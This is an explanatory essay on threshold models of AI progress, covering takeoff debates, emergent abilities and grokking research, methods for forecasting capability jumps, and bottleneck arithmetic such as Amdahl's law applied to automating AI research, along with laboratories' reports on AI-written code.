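# Threshold models of AI progress: why smooth data may come before an abrupt change

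## What is a threshold model of AI progress?

In a threshold model of AI progress, some quantity changes gradually until it passes a critical value, and then the behaviour of the whole system changes abruptly. People who use such a model usually accept that AI has improved steadily so far, but they doubt that anyone can extrapolate that trend much further.

Water heating on a stove is an everyday example. The flame supplies heat at a constant rate, and the water's temperature rises smoothly until it reaches about 100°C. Extra heat then stops warming the water and starts turning it into steam, which takes up more than a thousand times the space. The water changes state abruptly even though the total heat supplied keeps increasing smoothly. Each additional unit of heat now has a different effect, and in this sense boiling is a small regime change, which is a lasting change in the rules that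 govern a process rather than one unusually large step. Someone who had never seen water boil could not work out the boiling point from temperature readings between 60 and 80°C.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, use the example of a nuclear reaction. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a lump of uranium in which each neutron releases, on average, slightly less than one further neutron, so the reaction dies out. Adding a little more uranium raises the average above one, and the reaction runs away, although each neutron behaves as before. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect. Boiling is different because the flame determines its pace throughout, whereas the runaway reaction is driven by its own output. Most threshold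 accounts of AI concern a process that drives itself in this way.

### What the smooth curves measure

The steady trend lines in discussions of AI come from a handful of measures. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The problems might be mathematics questions or faults in real software that the system has to repair. Scores cannot go above 100%, so a benchmark stops being informative once the best systems get nearly everything right, and researchers need a harder one. That makes it difficult to compare systems built several years apart.

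Epoch AI, a research organisation, tries to get round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. A statistical procedure estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is from the pattern of which models do well on which tests. Two models can then share a scale even if they were never given the same test, provided that other models' results link their tests. The unit is a convention, like a degree of temperature, and a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in what a model can do in an office or a laboratory.

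METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more tangible unit called the time horizon. It measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model's horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this measure has followed a roughly exponential curve for some years, but they don't find the curve reassuring.

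Other measures track what goes into a model. Compute is the amount of arithmetic a developer uses to train or run it. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance developers get from a given amount of compute, and it doubles when a new method reaches the same score with half the arithmetic. "Effective compute" is the product of the two, so a developer with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

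None of these measures directly captures how much AI research a machine could do unaided, or how well it would learn an unfamiliar job. This gap leaves room for threshold accounts, many of which rest on a hidden variable, a quantity that drives the outcome but does not appear in the metric people are watching. In the cook's case that variable is temperature, and someone who weighed the pan instead of using a thermometer would have recorded an almost flat line up to the boil.

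### Three distinctions

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Arguments about takeoff often fail to distinguish its speed from its continuity, or what AI can do from how it affects the world.

Speed is how much calendar time progress takes. Continuity is whether progress avoids discontinuities, which are jumps in some metric far above its earlier trend. Researchers often express the size of a jump as the number of years of past progress gained at once. The AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French research centre, lists speed and continuity as separate factors, because progress can be continuous and still fast. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony is invisible for a day or two and covers the dish a few hours later, though its growth follows the same curve throughout. Scott Alexander made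 the same point on his blog Astral Codex Ten with Mount Everest, where any two spots a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but the slope is still dangerously steep. He was writing about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Many people had been calling that kind of takeoff "slow".

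The best-known account of continuous but fast progress is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they wrote with two of their critics, they write that they expect continuous progress that accelerates sharply around the time AI automates AI research. In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives about a year after AI automates coding.

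A supplement, the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, gives the arithmetic behind the final stretch. Its authors imagine an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research, and estimate that human researchers working alone would need 95 years to get from there to superintelligence through better software. They also estimate that such an AI would make research go 250 times as fast. Ninety-five years at that rate is between four and five months. There is no jump anywhere in this calculation, only a very large multiplier. (The authors' 80% range for the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million, so nobody should lean on the exact figure.)

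The remaining distinction is between AI capability and its effects, which can change at different rates. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky remarked that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that regulators and institutions account for the rest of the delay. An AI that did the design in an hour would be a real advance in capability but would have almost no effect on anyone's health. Effects can also change abruptly while capability grows steadily. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody reports a modest benchmark gain in a third-tier journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is unrecognisable by the end. Anyone who claims that there is, or isn't, a threshold therefore has to say whether they mean in capability or in its effects.

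### How the idea developed

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of a threshold to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon outstrip human powers. The statistician I. J. Good sketched a mechanism in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". The term now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good's threshold is the point at which machines become better than people at designing machines. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the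 twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is little evidence about whether the mechanism would work if such a machine were built.

In a 2008 blog debate, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how abrupt AI progress would be. Hanson expected it to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades and no single decisive moment. Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Alexander notes that Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, but that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading.

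In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined the critical point more precisely as the crossover, beyond which the system improves mainly through its own work rather than that of its human developers.

Four years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano shifted the argument to the period before any such point. In ["Takeoff speeds"], Christiano (2018) reasoned that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before they can build the thing itself. He therefore expected a very intelligent AI to have transformed the world before an incredibly intelligent one exists. By a "slow" takeoff he meant one in which AI has large effects sooner, and he proposed to test for it by whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

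Yudkowsky replies that such precursors exist but do not matter much. About an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical, but it produced little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew a fifth as fast. He argues that an AI with 95% of the necessary ideas need not have close to 95% of the impact, or even 10%. I think these examples refute any general rule that a near-miss must have nearly the full effect. They do not show that AI will be like the pile, and Christiano can point to many technologies, including ships and chess programs, that became useful gradually.

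### Who holds what today

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI will probably cross at least one threshold. Their main evidence is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains, but are three or four times larger and somewhat rewired, and only humans went to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their case for danger does not depend on AI crossing a threshold, because they think an AI that surpassed humanity slowly would be just as lethal.

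In AI 2027, the central reason for an abrupt change is a feedback loop: more capable AIs do research faster, and faster research makes them more capable. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explained this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same forecasters put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than in their earlier model, largely because they now expect less of a speed-up from AI before that point. This makes their account more threshold-like, because a smaller share of the acceleration would be visible in advance.

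Christiano expects gradual progress because of what AI developers are trying to do. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential. AI companies, by contrast, work constantly to make their systems useful, so they would already have found most of the easy improvements. He still expects growth to become explosive eventually, but after a conspicuous build-up.

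The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress the long causal chain between a gain in capability and a change in society. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Improving an AI's technical design does not remove those limits, so they think even self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence. They still consider "normal" technology important, and compare AI to electricity.

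Yudkowsky is at one extreme of this debate and "AI as Normal Technology," by Narayanan and Kapoor, is at the other, but they agree that institutions are slow and will hold back the effects of quite capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the effects will be gradual, while Yudkowsky concludes that they will stay small until an AI can get around the institutions altogether.

### Two candidate thresholds and the problem they share

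Two candidates for the critical point recur in these accounts. One is the full automation of AI research. As long as a necessary task still needs people, it is a bottleneck task and limits the speed of the whole process, however fast machines do the rest. When AI takes over the last such task, human speed no longer limits the process.

The other candidate is general agency, the ability to pursue goals over long periods in unfamiliar settings. A system that fully had this ability would be strong AGI, meaning AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans, faster and at lower cost. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory, or an inability to keep learning, may be holding current systems back, and that things could "click" once developers fix it. Alternatively, several abilities may each have to become good enough before the combination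 works. A system with general agency could presumably do AI research, so the two thresholds could be crossed at the same time. They could also be crossed separately, since an AI might automate an entire research laboratory and still be very bad at running a restaurant.

Either way, the account is hard to test in advance if the world looks normal until the threshold. Yudkowsky has said that he expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. Another year of ordinary growth would fit his view, but it would also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's. When the AI 2027 authors and their critics met to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, they found none. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes the same problem in judging the present, which could be the middle of a rush into the singularity or something like the boom years of the personal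 computer.

The sceptics have a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a disappointing new model should not draw anyone towards their view, and that a breakthrough should not drive anyone away, because their thesis concerns how AI spreads through society. Their reasoning is consistent, but it means that most of the AI measurements described above cannot be used to test their position.

How easily evidence can contradict a threshold model depends on what its proponents commit to beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where the thresholds are or how close current systems are to them, which leaves little for a benchmark to contradict. AI 2027 names the quantity that drives its scenario and gives figures for it. In that scenario, software progress by early 2026 is 1.5 times as fast with AI as it would be with humans alone. That figure could be shown to be wrong, but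 only after someone works out how to measure it.

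## How can steady improvement produce a sudden change in what is observed?

In the simplest threshold mechanism, a hidden variable rises smoothly. The metric that people watch stays close to zero until the variable nears a certain level, then climbs almost to its maximum over a short range of that variable. This mechanism needs no feedback loop or new kind of AI.

In some jobs with several steps, one mistake spoils the result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ.

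| Success rate per step | Success rate, 10 steps | Success rate, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Every gain in reliability makes a visible difference on the ten-step job. On the hundred-step job, a worker who improves from 90% to 95% reliability per step has halved the error rate but still fails almost every time. Improving again to 99% raises the success rate from about one job in 170 to more than one in three. The success rate rises from 10% to 90% while p, the reliability per step, moves only from 97.7% to 99.9%.

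Nothing has jumped here. The function pⁿ is smooth, and anyone who knew p and n could calculate the whole curve in advance. The surprise comes from recording finished jobs and nothing else. A small test makes it worse: at p = 0.95, someone who tries 50 hundred-step jobs has roughly a 74% chance of seeing no success at all, and would write down a zero. (The formula also leaves out error correction, which complicates its use for the time horizons of AI agents.)

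### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Language models let researchers study this experimentally. They learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and their loss measures how badly they predict. Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, but scores on particular tasks sometimes don't improve as smoothly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper collected dozens of examples, including a set of arithmetic problems, mostly three-digit addition and subtraction. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on these over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2×10²² training operations, in a model with 13 billion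 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Google's LaMDA models did not show this rise until about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

In another case, flat results misled experts. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later beat chance with about eight times the compute.

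In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Their argument is the compounding formula. Suppose a model's chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with its size. If the task is to write a five-digit answer and the marker gives credit only when all five digits are right, the score is roughly the fifth power of that chance. (They concede that the digits are not really independent.)

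"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the effect of scoring on two arithmetic tasks, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability appeared abruptly as model size increased. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the strict scoring. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the target text. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model puts the most probability on the right option, and none otherwise.

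The paper's most persuasive evidence may be the jumps that the researchers created on purpose. They trained a series of networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they redefined success as an error below a fixed cutoff, an "emergent" ability to reconstruct images appeared.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) makes a narrower claim than its title suggests, since it explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities. Later studies have found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve only after the model's loss fell below a certain level, even when measured by the probability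 the model assigned to the correct answer rather than by accuracy. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary.

A practical objection is that an all-or-nothing metric is often the one people care about. A customer who needs a hundred-step job finished gains little if the AI fails at step 60 instead of step 20. A metric that gives partial credit changes the graph, but the job still goes from almost never finished to usually finished over a small range of p, the chance of success at each step.

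Some readers drew a conclusion from this dispute that matters for threshold models. An article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) discussed the Schaeffer paper under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That follows only if somebody identifies the smooth quantity beneath each jump before the jump happens.

### Grokking: progress inside the network

The clearest evidence on that point comes from networks small enough for researchers to analyze in detail. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The network was trained on half of all possible equations and tested on the rest.

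A neural network trained on some of a set of equations got those almost perfectly right in under 1,000 steps, in effect memorising them. It made very little progress on the unseen equations until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. This late generalisation is called grokking. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, when the network saw between 25% and 30% of the equations, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. For some operations, the network never generalised within the training budget, and on one polynomial it failed even with 95% of the equations. A flat test score alone could not have shown whether the network was about to succeed or would still be failing when the budget ran out.

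Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait before test accuracy rises. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Test accuracy rose sharply after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it adds using trigonometry. It converts the two numbers, a and b, into angles on a circle and adds the angles. For every possible answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets how fast the angle turns. This cosine is largest when c is the right answer. The network does this at five frequencies (values of w) at once, and the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

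Knowing this, the team could define two progress measures, quantities inside a network that change gradually before its behaviour does. For the first, they deleted everything except the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how well it still predicted. For the second, they deleted only the five frequencies and measured how much worse the network performed on its training data. They then applied both measures to copies of the network saved earlier in training.

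Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the answers, and the five frequencies played no part. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it developed the trigonometric method, and both measures moved steadily while ordinary training loss and test loss stayed flat. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay, which constantly pushes the parameters towards small values during training, removed the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly dropped. The abrupt change was therefore the removal of the memorised answers, and the network had learned the general method well before then.

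Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, had already found something similar in networks learning parities, where the answer depends on whether a few bits in a longer string add up to an odd or an even number. The network has to discover which bits count. Learning looks abrupt, as if the network had found the solution by luck, but their mathematical analysis shows that training strengthens the correct solution throughout, in a way "invisible to loss and error metrics".

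### Finding the precursor before the jump

These experiments are good evidence that an abrupt change in behaviour can have a gradual cause, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change. Nanda and colleagues' first measure requires the five frequencies, which they got from the finished network. At epoch 5,000 the information was already in the weights, but nobody yet knew what to look for. The team writes that they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism first and then apply the resulting measure to earlier stages of training.

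A general-purpose measure would avoid the problem. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers some, and reports that they reveal the hidden progress on parities, modular addition and a related algebra task without task-specific analysis. However, researchers chose those tasks because they already knew a jump was coming, so the results don't show how often the measures would give a false alarm when no jump is coming.

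Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested alarms in this stricter way. It is a single-author preprint about very small models, so its numbers need replication, but its design suits the question unusually well. The ability was induction, in which a model notices that a sequence is repeating and copies what came next the last time. Earlier research had identified a precursor, a component that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and other chance elements of training. The ability arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor crossed its alarm level a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of training. An alarm based on the model's loss ranked the runs equally well by arrival time but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the jump was already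 under way. Early gains in copying did not predict when the ability would arrive.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new runs. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language. These results are impressive, but the method requires knowing the precursor and being able to inspect the network.

In the next experiment, Howe built a language in which looking back at the previous token, the precursor to induction, is useful on its own, then trained 10 networks in conditions that prevented induction from ever forming. The precursor set off the alarm in all 10. Requiring the precursor and early copying behaviour to appear together eliminated the false alarms, but choosing that combination took a good understanding of the mechanism. A general-purpose alarm designed without such knowledge had earlier seemed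 to give 34,200 steps of warning on a grokking task, but it failed when Howe tried it on new runs in which no jump was coming.

### How far ahead forecasts have worked

Howe's forecasts concern one training run. A developer planning a larger model must instead predict from existing models what the new one will be able to do.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a clever way to do this for abilities that current models do not show at all. Fine-tuning means giving a trained model some further training on examples of a particular task. They noticed that fine-tuned models start to succeed at a task earlier, at a higher pre-training loss, than models that merely see a few examples in the prompt. The more fine-tuning data, the earlier the start. So they fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data D and fitted a curve for E, the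 loss at which the ability appears:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the point at which an untuned model should begin to succeed.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of a model with 3 billion parameters, then compared its forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were close to the true point. They then discarded the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 2.3 times for a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 times for a test of common sense.

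This foresight is real but limited. By the figures in Wei and colleagues' paper, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion version, so a fourfold warning would not have spanned the gap between them. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with a factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for abilities already visible in small models. They also predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 series would begin to succeed on a much harder programming test at roughly 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion.

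*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment called DataDecide, in which tiny models made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable at 0.01% of the target compute. These predictions help identify which of several training datasets will produce the better large model, but they don't show when a missing ability will appear.

Random variation between training runs can also make gradual change look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating the training with hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of networks that could handle the longer numbers and one of networks that could not. As the networks grew, the share in the successful cluster increased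 gradually, but the most common result jumped. Most published scaling curves show one network at each size. A researcher who trained networks this way could get either a sudden leap or a gentle slope, depending on the seeds.

They found the same pattern in a more realistic setting. They reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they could not follow the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, every copy scored about as well as random guessing or better. The two groups also appeared when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, so strict scoring had not caused the split.

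In principle, a developer could therefore see the share of successful runs rise while the typical run was still failing. Zhao and colleagues don't turn this into a forecast with a stated lead time, and they note that training many copies of a large model costs too much. There is also a limit to how early the warning can come. In their addition experiment, the first successes appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, and no number of extra seeds would have revealed anything in smaller networks.

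All of these methods require something that an outside observer of AI usually lacks. Snell and colleagues needed to know which task to fine-tune on, Howe needed a known precursor and access to the network's internals, and Zhao and colleagues needed many copies of the same model. An observer who has only published benchmark scores can't tell from a row of zeros whether an ability is nearly complete or will never arrive. Partial credit and larger tests would help, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed, but only if someone has thought to test for the ability. A warning sign that didn't depend on the mechanism, such as critical slowing down, would also help if AI development showed one.

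This limits what either side can conclude from these experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that flat measured performance reveals little about underlying changes. But a hidden variable is easy to propose and often easy to find in hindsight, so the experiments support a threshold account only if its proponents name the variable in advance and say how it should change. The claim that general AI will be foreseeable must meet the same requirement, because a smooth precursor gives no warning if nobody can identify it until afterwards.

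### Why one jump is not a regime change

Even a real and unforeseen jump in one ability does not change the pace of AI progress. GPT-3 suddenly succeeded at three-digit arithmetic while overall loss was falling smoothly across its family of models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as a common pattern and mentions a list of 137 abilities that researchers had classed as emergent. If an index gave equal weight to 137 such abilities, and one of them went from 0% to 100% overnight, the index would rise by 0.7 points. If the jumps were spread over many model sizes, the index could appear to rise steadily. A smooth composite score such as the ECI therefore does not show that each ability it includes improved smoothly.

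Grokking is an even clearer example of a sudden jump without a regime change. The training procedure is the same before, during and after the jump, with the same pressure towards small parameters. Afterwards the network answers nearly every question correctly, so it has little room to improve. It doesn't learn other tasks any faster, and it doesn't influence how the next network is built. After a regime change, by contrast, a further unit of effort or compute would produce a different amount of progress.

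A jump in one ability would have that effect only if the ability helped produce better AI. Suppose that AI systems' reliability on each step of a hundred-step research job rose from 95% to 99%, which would raise the share of such jobs they completed from 0.6% to 37%. Laboratories could then give these systems a great deal of work that their staff previously had to do. How much faster research went would depend on the work that still needed people.

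## Why might automating all of AI research matter far more than automating most of it?

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 working days. People spend 90 of them writing code, running experiments and tabulating results, and the other ten deciding what to try and whether to believe the results. An AI system then takes over the 90 days of work and finishes it in nine. The decisions still take ten days, so the project takes 19 days and research goes about 5.3 times as fast. If the AI then becomes another hundred times faster, it finishes its share in under an hour, but the project still takes slightly more than ten days. If the AI could also make the decisions at that speed, the whole project would take less than an hour.

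This is the arithmetic behind the bottleneck argument for a threshold at full automation.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers know this reasoning as Amdahl's law. Let f be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and let s be how many times faster the AI does that part. If the job used to take one unit of time, the human part still takes 1 − f and the automated part takes f/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

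speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share automated (f) | Speed-up if s = 10 | Speed-up if s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

If automated work is 10 times as fast as human work (s = 10), automating the last tenth of the work raises the overall speed-up from 5.3 to 10, which is less than a doubling. If s = 1,000, the speed-up rises from 9.9 to 1,000. The last tenth is therefore decisive only if automated work is very fast. While people still do some of the work, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share, however large s is. The speed-up rises continuously with f, but for s = 1,000 half of the total gain comes from automating the final tenth of a percentage point.

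A ratio of a thousand is plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. But a thousand extra workers would speed up research less than one worker who is a thousand times faster, because some steps have to happen in order.

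Amdahl's formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the human part takes as long as it did before, but neither has to be true. If people whose own work is now done by the AI help their colleagues with the remaining decisions and halve the time they take, the speed-up at f = 0.9 and s = 1,000 is about 20 instead of 9.9. People can also judge one batch of results while the AI produces the next. But automation can also create human work. In the opening example, five extra days spent checking the AI's output would cut the speed-up from 9.9 to 6.6.

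### Complementary tasks and weak links

In economists' version of the argument, staff can move to wherever they are most useful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this version to AI research, adapting a model that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built to study economic growth. The tasks in the model are complements, meaning that a surplus of one makes up at most partly for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it does. At σ = 0, a surplus doesn't help at all, just as spare wheels don't help a car factory that has run out of engines. At higher values, a laboratory short of good hypotheses can make some progress by testing many mediocre ones.

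If L researchers work alongside unlimited AI labour that can do a share α of the tasks, the most research they can produce is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0 this is L/(1 − α), the same ceiling as Amdahl's. When AI takes over nine tenths of the tasks, all the staff crowd into the remaining tenth and get through ten times as much of it. Tadepalli's baseline is σ = 0.61, a value he takes from an Epoch AI model of automation, and it changes the picture a great deal. Putting AI labour worth 1,000 times the human staff into his equations gives these multiples of the research that the humans would produce alone:

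| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 207 |
| 99% | 100 | 958 |
| 100% | 1,001 | 1,001 |

In the first column, automating the last tenth of the tasks multiplies research output by a hundred. In the second, it multiplies output by about five, because most of the acceleration has already happened. So the case for a sharp threshold at full automation depends heavily on σ, and nobody knows its value for AI research. Tadepalli uses a range from 0 to 0.83, and notes that estimates of how well computing power can replace research labour vary from fixed proportions to easy substitution.

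The economists expect muted effects before full automation because of the Baumol effect. As some tasks become very cheap, the ones that haven't improved make up a growing share of the total cost and eventually determine how fast the whole grows. According to Tadepalli, this is why Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these lagging tasks "weak links" in the title of a 2026 working paper on why they restrain growth.

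Tadepalli departs from the earlier model on this point. In his version, people always keep some share of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks quickly enough and the AI labour also becomes cheaper to run (the condition on loop gain, the strength of the feedback from AI progress to further progress).

### What the laboratories report about themselves

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

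Writing code is only one part of research, so that 80% is not the f in Amdahl's law. Suppose coding used to take up 30% of researchers' time, and Claude now does 80% of it ten times as fast. Then f is 0.24, and research goes about 1.3 times as fast. Even if all the coding became instantaneous, research would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

A second figure is closer to f. Anthropic sorted its model research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision, and give the share in March as 1%. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic published only the totals, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so nobody outside can check them.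 If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 staff, the median respondent estimated that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Claude also produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law, and staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

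OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This measures how much compute the company devotes to AI labour, which could grow a hundredfold without producing a hundred times the research. OpenAI and Google also say that they use AI in almost all of their technical work, but that doesn't show how much of the work would stop without people. All these figures come from companies with an interest in seeming advanced, and each measures something different.

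Outside measurement has been difficult, partly because AI has become so useful. METR (2026) tried to compare how fast software developers worked with and without AI, but a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those who refused probably gained the most from AI, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that the data were unreliable, but thought it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

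Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people judging their own work. In a METR survey (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group examined, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

### Has the pace of progress changed?

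The bottleneck argument is about how fast AI itself improves, which none of these numbers directly measures. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a boost to staff productivity roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this. Ten times a fourfold boost is fortyfold, and the post argued that speeding up all the researchers about fivefold would be enough to double progress.

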